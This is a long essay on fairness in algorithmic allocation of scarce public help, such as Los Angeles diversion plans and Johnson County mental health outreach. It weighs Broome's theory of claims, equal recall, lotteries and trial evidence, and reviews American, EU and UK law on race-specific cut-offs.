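The philosopher John Broome developed this idea in his essay *Fairness* (1990). Castro (2024), in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, explains that a person has a claim to a good when a duty to them gives us a reason to provide it. Claims can come from need, rights or debts of gratitude. If helping someone would also save the city money, that is another reason to help them, but it doesn't strengthen their claim. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

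An indivisible good cannot be shared out in proportion to people's claims. Two patients with equal claims to one kidney cannot have half each, and it would be absurd to throw the kidney away to keep things even. Broome's solution is a lottery. The loser gets no kidney, but Broome regards her chance of getting one as a "surrogate" satisfaction of her claim. A patient with a stronger claim should have a better chance.

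Fairness in this sense concerns only how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if they all get nothing. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects that fairness itself requires satisfying claims. The dispute matters here because an office that wrote no plans would have a recall of 0% in every group, and so meet the equal-recall standard. Broome can still object to this, because he thinks that goodness requires meeting people's claims even where fairness does not. On either view, the case for equal recall needs a second premise, that the programme should also help as many people in need as it fairly can.

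Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that the greater good can also outweigh fairness. If a rescuer can save either five people or one, he argues, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but the rescuer should save the five without tossing it. His theory therefore does not tell a city to equalise recall regardless of how many true positives it loses. Losing three out of 109, as in Los Angeles, seems worthwhile. Falling from 72 to 16, as in the earlier example with 90 places, may well be too much.

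Sune Holm applied the theory to algorithms in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). Holm argues that the competing statistical criteria share one idea of fairness and differ over what gives a person a claim. According to Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Holm thinks that claims rest on outcomes, not predictions. On this view, a patient has a claim to a kidney because she needs one, whatever a model predicted about her.

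1. People in need have equally strong claims to help.
2. The programme cannot help them all, so it should give them equal chances.
3. Equal recall gives people in need equal chances, whichever group they belong to.

Each step is open to dispute.

### Passing over someone at higher risk

Equalising recall usually means using a different cut-off for each group. In the earlier example with 500 places, the cut-offs were 68.5% in group A and 56.5% in group B. Somebody in group A with a 68% chance of being in need therefore missed out, while somebody in group B with a 57% chance got a place. The person in group A can complain that the staff had more reason to think she needed help than the person in group B, and that they would have given her a place if she had been in group B.

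Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) formalised a similar complaint about pretrial detention in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*. They proved that, for a given number of detentions, using the same risk cut-off for everybody prevents the most violent crime. Equalising detention rates or false positive rates across races generally requires different cut-offs. They add that a single cut-off satisfies one important understanding of equality, because it holds everybody to the same standard.

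"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" used ProPublica's data to model a court that detained 30% of defendants in Broward County, Florida. With the same risk cut-off for everyone, the court would have detained 32% of the black defendants who committed no violent crime in the next two years, and 14% of the white ones. To close that gap, it would have had to release some high-risk defendants and detain some lower-risk ones. Violent crime by released defendants would have risen by an estimated 7%. The harm is different when an assistive programme equalises recall, because it no longer reaches some people in need, but the complaint about unequal standards is the same.

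Unequal rates can also arise without unequal treatment, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out. When one group has more people at the top of the scale, applying the same cut-off to everybody produces different rates. Philosophers disagree about how much the rates matter. Castro and Loi cite Brian Hedden (2021) for arguments that fairness does not require equal error rates, and Deborah Hellman (2020) for the view that unequal error rates are morally significant.

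Rodolfa and colleagues reply that separate cut-offs make explicit a choice that agencies already make. Suppose an agency keeps a single cut-off but picks a less accurate model because its results are more even across groups. Someone who would have got a place under the more accurate model will lose it, even though the agency had the data to see how high that person's risk was. This is a good reply to an official who would accept the fairer model but not separate cut-offs, but a critic who would always use the most accurate model with one cut-off can reject both.

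That critic has to explain why a higher score means a stronger claim. In Los Angeles, each person will either come back within six months or not, and a score of 57% reflects how much the records show about that in advance, not how badly the person needs help. If two groups have the same prevalence and only one has people with very high scores, the records are probably more informative about that group. A person in need in the other group then misses out because the office knows little about people like her, which hardly seems a reason to discount her claim.

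A single cut-off can even conceal deliberate discrimination. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. An official who wants to free every white defendant uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the same information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only black defendants. Where a high score brings help, an office could keep a group off the list by leaving out information about its members. Lenders once did much the same when they judged applicants only by their neighbourhood so that they could refuse creditworthy members of minorities.

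The disagreement is therefore about whether the strength of a person's claim depends on their need or on the evidence of it. Holm says it depends on need, and Castro and Loi are not convinced. If it depends on evidence, the person with a 68% chance of being in need has a stronger claim than the one with a 57% chance. Even then, Broome's theory would not support a single cut-off, because he finds it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance at all. A cut-off of 62.5% would give a place to someone at 63% and nothing to someone at 62%.

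The size of the difference between two people's chances of having a claim matters more than whether there is a difference. Choosing someone at 57% over someone at 68% is a modest departure from the ranking, and the records may not justify much confidence in the order anyway. Choosing someone at 10% over someone at 80%, as equal recall would in the example with 90 places, is much harder to defend because the second person is far more likely to have a claim.

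*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) argues for a different standard, under which a procedure is non-discriminatory if it achieves equal predictive values across groups. A small programme would rarely meet it. One predictive value is precision, which was 70% and 60% for the two groups in the earlier example, where 160 places were filled by highest score. The other is one minus the false omission rate, which depends almost entirely on prevalence when places are few. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* gives another reason to doubt this standard. It argues that fairness does not require correcting a hiring process afterwards just to make it well calibrated, and that we should judge algorithms as we judge discrimination in job markets.

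### Equal rates without equal chances

The third step of the argument is false as it stands. Castro and Loi point out that a rate such as recall describes a whole group and need not equal any member's chance of being selected. Most models always give the same score to the same records, so once the Los Angeles office had its records for 1 January 2017, the ranking determined who would be on the list. Recall was 0.6%, but none of the people who were going to return had a 0.6% chance of a place, because 109 were certain to get one and the other 18,265 were certain not to.

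Recall can also be equal across each of two characteristics, such as race and sex, but unequal across combinations of them. Suppose that 100 black women, 100 black men, 100 white women and 100 white men are in need, and that the programme reaches 5, 15, 15 and 5 of them respectively. Recall is 10% for black people, white people, women and men. But only 5% of black women in need get a place, compared with 15% of black men.

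Equal recall guarantees only that, if all we know about someone is that they were in need, learning their group tells us nothing more about whether they got a place. Castro and Loi suggest that a defender of parity might speak of equal chances for "statistical individuals", such as the average woman who will repay a loan, though they think much work remains before this could justify the criteria. The guarantee is still worth something to a city worried that race affects who gets help, but it doesn't show that each person's claim has been given its due.

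Castro tries to rescue Holm's idea by asking about causes. A kidney lottery can be fair even if its result was in some sense determined in advance, as long as nobody lost because of who they knew. We can check this by asking whether any of the losers would have won with friends at the hospital. Kusner and colleagues developed a test of this kind, called counterfactual fairness, for protected attributes such as race and sex. It also accounts for how these attributes affect the other information a model uses, such as an applicant's grades.

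This test does not justify recall parity. The woman in group A with a 68% chance would have got a place as a member of group B if everything else about her had stayed the same, so the separate cut-offs fail the simplest version of the test. They might pass a fuller version if belonging to group B would also have given her a thinner record and a lower score. Checking that requires a causal model of how the records came about. Castro also allows that a protected attribute may sometimes be relevant to a person's claim, in which case a fair procedure could take it into account.

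### Drawing lots

A more direct response is to give people real chances through a lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that programmes should often do this when goods are scarce. They do not extend the argument to criminal trials, because defendants are each entitled to a judgement on their own case and do not compete with one another. The Los Angeles plans come from a prosecutor's office, but there are only 150 of them, so people do compete for them.

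In the weighted lottery that Jain and colleagues describe, a person's chance in each draw is proportional to the strength of their claim. A very small programme that ran this lottery across its whole pool would reach too few people in need. Suppose a programme has 150 places, and its pool contains 1,000 people with a 70% chance of being in need and 399,000 with a 4% chance. Giving all the places to people in the first group would reach about 105 people in need. A lottery weighted by these chances would give the first group only about six places, because the second group is so large, and would reach about 10 people in need.

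Brad Hooker objected to weighted lotteries on moral grounds too. Jain and colleagues adapt his objection to two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of surviving the treatment and the other with 1%. If the second patient won the lottery, it would be very unfair to the first.

Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots among those near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year. With places for a quarter of them, picking the people with the highest scores was right 63.3% of the time on average. Filling half the places this way and the rest by lottery among people on either side of the cut-off reduced that by only 0.8%. Randomising reduces accuracy more when places are scarcer, so the Los Angeles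 office would need to check the effect at its own capacity. But in the example above, a lottery confined to the 1,000 people with a 70% chance would not reduce accuracy, and would give each of them a 15% chance of a place.

Another of their methods uses the model's instability to decide who enters a lottery. They trained 11 versions of a model on different halves of the training data, gave places to everybody whom all 11 ranked high enough, and drew lots among people whom only some versions ranked high enough. The more versions selected a person, the better that person's chance. For a random forest, the type of model used in Los Angeles, this assigned 32% of the places by lottery and lowered precision by 0.2%. Drawing lots for the same number of places near the cut-off lowered precision by 0.6%.

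Lotteries also help people whom several agencies would otherwise turn away. If four agencies rank people from the same records, somebody just below the cut-off may miss out on all four. If each agency instead gave that person an independent 15% chance, they would have a 48% chance of getting at least one place. Jain and colleagues found in simulations that a small loss of precision could produce a much larger fall in the share of people rejected by every decision-maker.

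Drawing lots does not by itself equalise recall, because the people near a common cut-off may come mostly from one group. An office that wanted both a lottery and equal recall could first divide the places among the groups and then hold a partial lottery within each. It would have to include the lottery when it ran the merge on a past cohort, because randomising may lower precision more in one group than in another.

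James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood objected in 2015 that it is almost impossible to calculate how much weight each claim deserves. Sharadin replies that this does not undermine Broome's account of what fairness requires. Jain and colleagues add that the difficulty affects any allocation method that has to compare people, including an ordinary ranking.

### When some people need help more

People in need can also have claims of different strength, which undermines the first step of the argument. Castro gives the example of therapy vouchers for people at risk of offending. Somebody who would commit many crimes without therapy may need it more than somebody who would commit one, but both count equally when recall is calculated.

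Suppose two groups each have 100 people in need, 20 of them severely, and the programme reaches 10 people in each group. All 10 people reached in the first group are in severe need, and none of those reached in the second are. Recall is 10% in both groups, but among people in severe need it is 50% in the first group and 0% in the second. The programme can detect this difference by calculating recall separately for severe cases, if its records show who they are.

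Officials with a parity target might even create such a gap if mild cases in one group are easier to find or cheaper to serve. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, and *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to this.

### Does the outreach in Johnson County work?

A place on a list is valuable only if the help does some good, and perhaps people have a claim to that benefit rather than to the place itself. The Johnson County programme is one of the few in this field with a randomised trial, reported in the preprint *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025). The trial tested whether outreach by the county's mobile crisis team reduced returns to jail, and at what level of risk it helped most. People at the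 top of the ranking might have had problems too severe for a phone call and a visit to make much difference.

About 8,000 people were eligible at any time. The team assigned each of them at random, once, to the outreach arm or the control arm. Every month the crisis team received 100 names from the outreach arm without knowing anybody's level of risk:

- 40 of the 50 people with the highest scores, all from the top fifth of the ranking
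- 40 people at random from the middle fifth
- 20 people at random from the bottom two-fifths

The researchers drew up control lists in the same way and followed everybody for a year. People in the control arm could still get help through the county's usual routes. The researchers compared people selected for outreach, whether or not staff managed to contact them, with people who were not selected.

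| Outcome within a year | Control arm | Estimated effect of selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Entered one of its programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Needed an ambulance | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Arrested in one of the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
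| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The trial gives good evidence that selection led more high-risk people to use mental health services. The evidence on jail is much weaker. The 95% interval for bookings runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 5, and the interval for days in jail runs from a fall of about 25 days to a rise of about 2. All the estimates for arrests and jail are in the hoped-for direction, but chance could explain them. The pandemic overlapped with everyone's follow-up year, reduced jail bookings in the county, and led the team to replace visits with letters.

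In the two lower tiers, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent. This supports the county's choice to start with the people at highest risk, and suggests that need and benefit are somewhat correlated here. The preprint's text gives 3,221 participants, but the numbers in the separate arms and tiers add up to 1,523. The standard errors fit the smaller figure.

The trial does not show whether the outreach works equally well for each racial group, because Rodolfa and colleagues do not report effects separately by race. It was also too small to reveal much about such differences. Even if the top tier had contained two groups of equal size, the effects on service use would have had to differ by about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance, which is more than the average effect. Yet the earlier argument that equal recall would improve outcomes in proportion across groups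 depends on equal effectiveness, an assumption that Rodolfa and colleagues said at the time needed testing.

Fairness also depends on the level of risk at which help works best. The Johnson County model predicted about equally well for each group near the top of the ranking, but further down it predicted less well for black people than for white and Hispanic people. If the outreach had worked best for people at moderate risk, the county would have had to choose them from the part of the ranking where the quality of the model's predictions differed most between groups.

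### When help works better for one group

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people in need, and a city programme has 200 places, all of which go to people in need. The help works for 40% of the people it reaches in group A and 20% in group B. The city could aim for equal recall, equal benefit or the greatest total benefit, and each aim requires a different split of places between the groups.

| Aim | Places in A and B | Recall in A and B | People whom the help works for |
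|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall | 100 and 100 | 10% and 10% | 40 and 20 |
| Equal benefit | 67 and 133 | 6.7% and 13.3% | 27 and 27 |
| Greatest benefit | 200 and 0 | 20% and 0% | 80 and 0 |

He, Burghardt and colleagues (2020) study the same conflict in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*. They distinguish inequality in who gets a treatment from inequality in how the groups fare afterwards, and look for the policy that does the most good while limiting both. In simulated data, strictly limiting the gap in outcomes greatly reduced the total benefit if similar people in both groups had to be given the same chance of treatment. Letting the policy favour one group recovered much of the loss. They also applied the method to school funding and test scores across the United States. Extra funding seemed to raise scores more in counties with more black families, so favouring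 those counties could narrow the gap and raise the average at once.

The conflict disappears in such cases because the disadvantaged group also benefits more. It is sharpest when the worse-off group benefits less, as it would if group B in the table were the poorer one. Equal benefit then requires giving most places to the group where each place does less good. Before a city chooses between these lists, it should find out why the help works less well in group B. If nobody on the team speaks the group's language, hiring someone who does would be better than moving places towards either group.

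Equal recall remains a reasonable default when nobody knows how the benefits differ, as is usual. It is also the right aim in principle if people in need are owed a fair chance of being offered help. If they are instead owed a better outcome, equal recall is only a proxy for that, and good evidence of unequal benefits would be a reason to depart from it.

### Offers that people do not take up

Many people never receive the help a programme offers them. In Johnson County the crisis team sometimes had out-of-date contact details, and some people refused help. The share of people in need who receive help is recall multiplied by the share of those selected who take it up. If recall is 10% in two groups but take-up is 60% in one and 30% in the other, 6% of people in need in the first group receive help and 3% in the second.

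Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that an agency that can only encourage people to accept help should judge fairness by who takes it up, not just by who gets the encouragement. One of her cases concerns reminders to renew benefits under SNAP, an American food aid programme. Choosing whom to remind simply by how much good the reminders were likely to do could produce large gaps in access. Among nonwhite recipients, how much people would benefit from staying on the programme was less closely linked to whether they responded to a reminder.

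Staff decisions can also affect whether a person with a given score gets a service. Zhou describes an Austrian tool that gave women and foreign citizens lower predictions, and so a lower priority for job training. The employment agency said that the scores would only inform its caseworkers. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether women would get less training, or whether less training would leave them worse off. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more broadly that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with outcomes for people.

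That is a good reason to look beyond the list, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because a person whom the programme never selects has nothing to take up. Zhou recommends examining take-up and the effect of the help separately, since they call for different remedies. Low take-up may call for a second visit, a simpler form or a more trusted messenger. An agency could instead select more people from the group with low take-up, but it would then use many of its places on offers that nobody accepts.

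### Starting from unequal need

Equal recall does not counteract existing disparities in need between groups. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledged this, so they also offered Los Angeles the option of setting recall in proportion to prevalence. A critic could argue that a city that helped create these disparities, for example through heavier policing, should not treat them as a neutral starting point.

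Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) call fairness measures "bias preserving" if a model that predicted the recorded outcomes perfectly would always satisfy them. Equal opportunity meets this definition in lending but not quite in a programme with 150 places, where even a perfect model does not guarantee equal recall. The concern behind the label still applies in both cases, because equal recall takes the recorded outcomes as its standard. Any injustice that produced those outcomes, or any bias in recording them, therefore affects each group's calculated share.

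An obvious alternative is to give priority to the worst off. John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. In *MinMax fairness*, Barsotti and Koçer (2022) build on his theory to propose a response to algorithmic bias. Equal recall partly resembles this priority because it makes the lowest group's recall as high as possible. But Rawls was concerned with people's prospects in life as a whole, and the group with the lowest recall may be the richest in the city.

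If the worst-off group is instead the one with the highest prevalence, priority could mean giving it every place and neglecting people in equal need in other groups. The better argument for priority is based on individuals' circumstances. Rodolfa and colleagues note in the trial report that black and Hispanic people in the United States are more than twice as likely as white people to live in poverty, and face greater barriers to good mental health care. A black person at risk of jail may therefore have fewer other places to turn to than a white person with the same score, and so a stronger claim to a scarce place. A city that had wronged a group might also owe its members some redress.

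Either reason could justify higher recall for one group, but neither makes prevalence the right measure of how much higher, because a group's prevalence does not measure how badly off each person in need is. If the records include housing, income or previous access to treatment, the programme could weight those directly, which would also help people in similar trouble in other groups. Redress is owed for what happened to the group, which present hardship does not fully capture, so it needs a separate argument. A city that accepts such an argument should say so openly instead of presenting the result as equal treatment.

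### Is "equality of opportunity" the right name?

Hardt and colleagues took the name "equal opportunity" from an ideal with a long history in political philosophy. In Rawls's version, people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The economist John Roemer separates circumstances, for which people are not responsible, from effort, for which they are. Because circumstances also affect how hard people try, he compares each person's effort with that of others in the same circumstances.

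Hoda Heidari and colleagues (2019) showed that several fairness criteria for algorithms are special cases of such theories, once we decide which facts about a person should count as their own responsibility. For equal opportunity, that fact is the outcome Y. Holding people responsible for Y makes some sense in lending, where repaying a loan is partly the borrower's own achievement. It makes much less sense in Los Angeles, where Y = 1 means being arrested or charged again, often after homelessness, addiction or illness, which is not a way of earning a diversion plan.

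If group differences in the outcome came entirely from circumstances, Roemer's approach would also lead to demographic parity rather than equal recall. We would compare people by their rank within their own group and treat those of equal rank alike, so the same share of each group would get places. A person in need would then have a lower chance of help in a group with a lot of need than in one with little, an odd result for a programme that exists to meet need.

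Broome's notion of a claim better suits a programme that can serve only a few of those in need, because a claim can rest on need without implying that the person has earned help. Health economists have a closer term, "horizontal equity", which means equal treatment for people with equal need.

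## May a public body use different cut-offs for different groups?

An agency can accept the moral case for equal recall and still be unable to act on it, because separate cut-offs use each person's group to decide who gets a place. Separate racial cut-offs are very hard to defend, and an American court would probably reject them. Measuring recall in each group is generally lawful. Using those measurements to choose among models carries a legal risk somewhere between the two.

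### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and equal protection

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It includes deliberate discrimination through a stand-in for that characteristic, such as literacy tests for voters, an example given by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* Disparate impact means that a rule which looks neutral has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Ranking everybody in Los Angeles by score raises a question of disparate impact, because it reached a smaller share of Hispanic people in need. Setting aside more places for Hispanic people raises a question of disparate treatment.

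The most relevant parts of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 are Title VII, which covers employment, and Title VI, which covers any programme that receives federal money. The Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution also binds every state and local government, whether or not it takes federal money. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the clause, and that a plaintiff must prove intent to discriminate. But if a government classifies people by race, even to help a disadvantaged group, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply a somewhat easier test to classifications by sex, and a much easier one to classifications by income.

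The unadjusted Los Angeles list is therefore constitutionally safe unless somebody chose it to disadvantage Hispanic people, while the list with equal recall needs a compelling justification. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to bar employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. That ban doesn't cover offers of social services, but it supports Singh and colleagues' view that group-specific cut-offs are unlawful in hiring.

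### The dispute over *Ricci*

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters. White candidates did much better than black and Hispanic candidates, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. The Court held that the city had acted because of race, which it could justify only with strong evidence that it would have lost the suit it feared.

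In discussing the merge, Rodolfa and colleagues cite a suggestion by Joshua Kroll and colleagues that *Ricci* might prohibit any adjustment for protected groups after a model has produced its scores. Jason Bent, Pauline Kim and others disagree. On their reading, New Haven went wrong by taking back a benefit, and an agency may still audit an algorithm and improve it for future decisions. The merge fits this description because it uses a past cohort to set the number of places for the next one and removes nobody from an existing list.

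This is a reasonable reading of *Ricci*. Although New Haven had not yet promoted anyone, the Court gave weight to the expectations of candidates who had studied for the exams, and it left employers free to consider race when they design a test. But this reading covers only the complaint that the agency changed the rules too late. Someone in the next cohort who misses out because their race has a higher cut-off can object to the cut-off itself, however early the agency announced it. *Ricci* was also a Title VII case, and the Court did not decide what the Equal Protection Clause would have required.

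### After *Students for Fair Admissions*

The Supreme Court applied that clause in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Rodolfa and colleagues, like the scholars they cite, wrote before this decision, which made their position much harder to defend.

Some of the Court's objections to the universities' use of race apply less to recall parity. The Court found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, too vague to measure, but an agency can measure recall. The Court also objected that the universities could not say when they would stop using race. An agency could stop using separate cut-offs once a single cut-off gave equal recall.

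Other objections apply fully. The Court held that race may not count against an applicant, and that because admissions places are limited, preferring some applicants necessarily disadvantages others. The same is true of a list of 150. The Court also criticised the racial categories as imprecise. The Los Angeles records held race and ethnicity in a single field, so the office could not have separated black Hispanic people from other Hispanic people. An agency that fixes in advance how many places each race will get could also be accused of racial balancing, even if it bases the numbers on need rather than population.

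Courts have also applied strict scrutiny to the distribution of scarce public aid. In *Vitolo v. Guzman* (2021), a federal appeals court blocked the use of race and sex to decide which restaurants got priority for a pandemic relief fund that was likely to run out. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas relied on the Harvard decision to stop the Minority Business Development Agency from presuming that members of certain races were disadvantaged.

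There is still a narrow exception for an agency that is remedying specific, identified, unlawful discrimination. Los Angeles would need evidence of such discrimination, and a general history of unequal policing would probably not be enough. Bent and others have argued that some race-conscious algorithms could survive strict scrutiny, and no decision described here concerned a predictive model. But a city lawyer asked to approve racial cut-offs today would have good reason to refuse.

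### What federal agencies have done since 2025

Until recently, federal rules also put some pressure on agencies to close gaps. Regulations under Title VI barred recipients of federal money from using methods that had a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) then deleted the relevant parts of its Title VI regulations, effective 10 December 2025.

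The Department argues that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court stated in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). It also argues that fear of liability leads recipients to look for unequal results and then remove them by treating racial groups differently, which it says the Equal Protection Clause forbids. An agency that measures recall by race and then sets different cut-offs for different races would be doing almost exactly what the Department describes.

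The same rule deleted a clause on affirmative action. That clause had required recipients to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination. It had also allowed them to act against conditions that limited a group's participation, even if they had not discriminated. Before the deletion, an agency could have cited the clause to support equalising recall, though it would still have had to satisfy the Constitution.

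The lost pressure had been weak in practice. *Sandoval* had already stopped private plaintiffs from suing under the disparate-impact regulations, and the Department of Justice describes its own enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". The Department made about 21,600 awards over four years, but had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews concerning its funds between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years. It does not know how many of those were about disparate impact alone.

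Other departments have followed. The Commerce Department's rule took effect on 16 April 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), the Department of Transportation (2026) published its own in June, and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule from the health department. These departments fund many of the schools, clinics and local agencies that might run such a programme. In November the Justice and Education Departments also withdrew seven civil-rights guidance documents, some of them for colleges dealing with race-conscious admissions (The EDU Ledger, *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*, 2026).

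Employment law is less settled, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and no department can repeal it. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The office found that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, according to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. The opinion, as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), would keep disparate impact only to expose intentional discrimination.

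Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that private and state-law claims are still possible. California, for example, allows disparate-impact claims against programmes that receive state money. An agency there may therefore have to justify a large gap in recall under state law, while the federal Constitution limits how the agency can close that gap.

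### Measuring recall, and the four-fifths rule

None of this makes it unlawful to measure recall by group. The Justice Department kept a provision that recipients should have racial and ethnic data showing how far members of minority groups benefit from their programmes. The department adds that such data can still help to prove intentional discrimination. If an agency finds a gap, plaintiffs will probably ask for the figures, but without them the agency could not tell whether its model had lower recall for one group.

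But federal support for collecting such data is weakening. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workers. The commission argues that it does not need the data and that collecting them may promote discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The proposal concerns employees, so it would not stop a programme from recording the race of the people it serves.

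Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule of thumb, a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count against an employer, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people.

The guidelines are losing even this limited standing. The federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would rescind its interpretive guidelines, though the National Law Review notes that this would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review.

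The change matters little for a programme that shares out help, because the rule never applied to recall or to social services. An agency can use a recall ratio of 0.8 as a signal to investigate, but passing the test gives it no legal protection, and setting racial cut-offs in order to pass would increase its legal risk.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law is more open to helping a disadvantaged group directly. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 lets member states adopt specific measures, known as positive action, to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. The directive permits such measures but does not require them, so an agency also needs a basis in national law.

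The EU's Court of Justice has set the limits mainly in cases about women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer could depart from it after considering each candidate. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that put a less qualified candidate ahead of a better qualified one. Separate cut-offs resemble the rejected rules, since they work automatically and pass over people with higher scores.

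*Badeck* (2000) is more favourable to different cut-offs. The court accepted a German rule that reserved at least half of certain training places for women, partly because the rule concerned training rather than jobs. A place in a support programme is more like a training place than a job, and a risk score is not a qualification. An agency would still be safer if staff could consider individual circumstances near the cut-off.

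EU data protection law also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, that an agency may need to measure recall by group. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits and services. A provider may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so an agency should check which text is in force.

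The exception concerns data and does not authorise unequal cut-offs, which still have to satisfy equality law. It also suits an audit better than the merge, because an auditor can delete the ethnicity data after calculating recall, while a programme with cut-offs that differ by ethnicity needs to know the ethnicity of everyone in each new pool.

In the United Kingdom, the public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. A British agency that never measured recall by group would risk a similar breach. The duty does not require the agency to equalise recall, and any positive action it takes has to be proportionate.

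### Group by something other than race

In three of the four programmes in which Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tested the merge, the groups depended on neighbourhood income, school poverty or being over-age, not on race. An American agency that has a rational reason for classifying by income or school poverty can usually defend doing so. Age distinctions are also easy to defend under the Constitution, though a separate statute limits them in federally funded programmes.

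An agency that equalises recall between poorer and richer areas gives up any guarantee of equal recall between racial groups. Suppose its programme covers two such groups, A and B, each with 500 people in need.

| | People in need in A and B | People in need reached in A and B | Recall in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer areas | 200 and 400 | 30 and 30 | 10% |
| Richer areas | 300 and 100 | 35 and 5 | 10% |
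| Total | 500 and 500 | 65 and 35 | 10% |

Recall is the same in both kinds of area, but it is 13% for group A and 7% for group B. Grouping by income narrows a racial gap only to the extent that the model misses poor people of every race.

The agency's motive matters too. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld new admissions rules at a selective high school in Virginia that reserved places for students from every middle school and gave weight to low income, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. But in July 2025 the Attorney General issued guidance to recipients of federal money that treats neutral criteria as unlawful if an organisation chooses them as a substitute for race. Although the guidance does not bind the courts, an agency that groups people by income should still have a reason that would hold even if every group had the same racial make-up, for instance that poor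 people have fewer other places to get help.

### Add places instead of moving them

Los Angeles could have kept its top 150 and written 68 more plans for people in the groups with lower recall. Nobody would then have lost a place to someone with a lower score, which removes the most sympathetic potential plaintiff. But the office would still be using ethnicity to decide who got the extra plans. Someone in the best-served group who fell just below the original cut-off could complain that a Hispanic person with a lower score got one.

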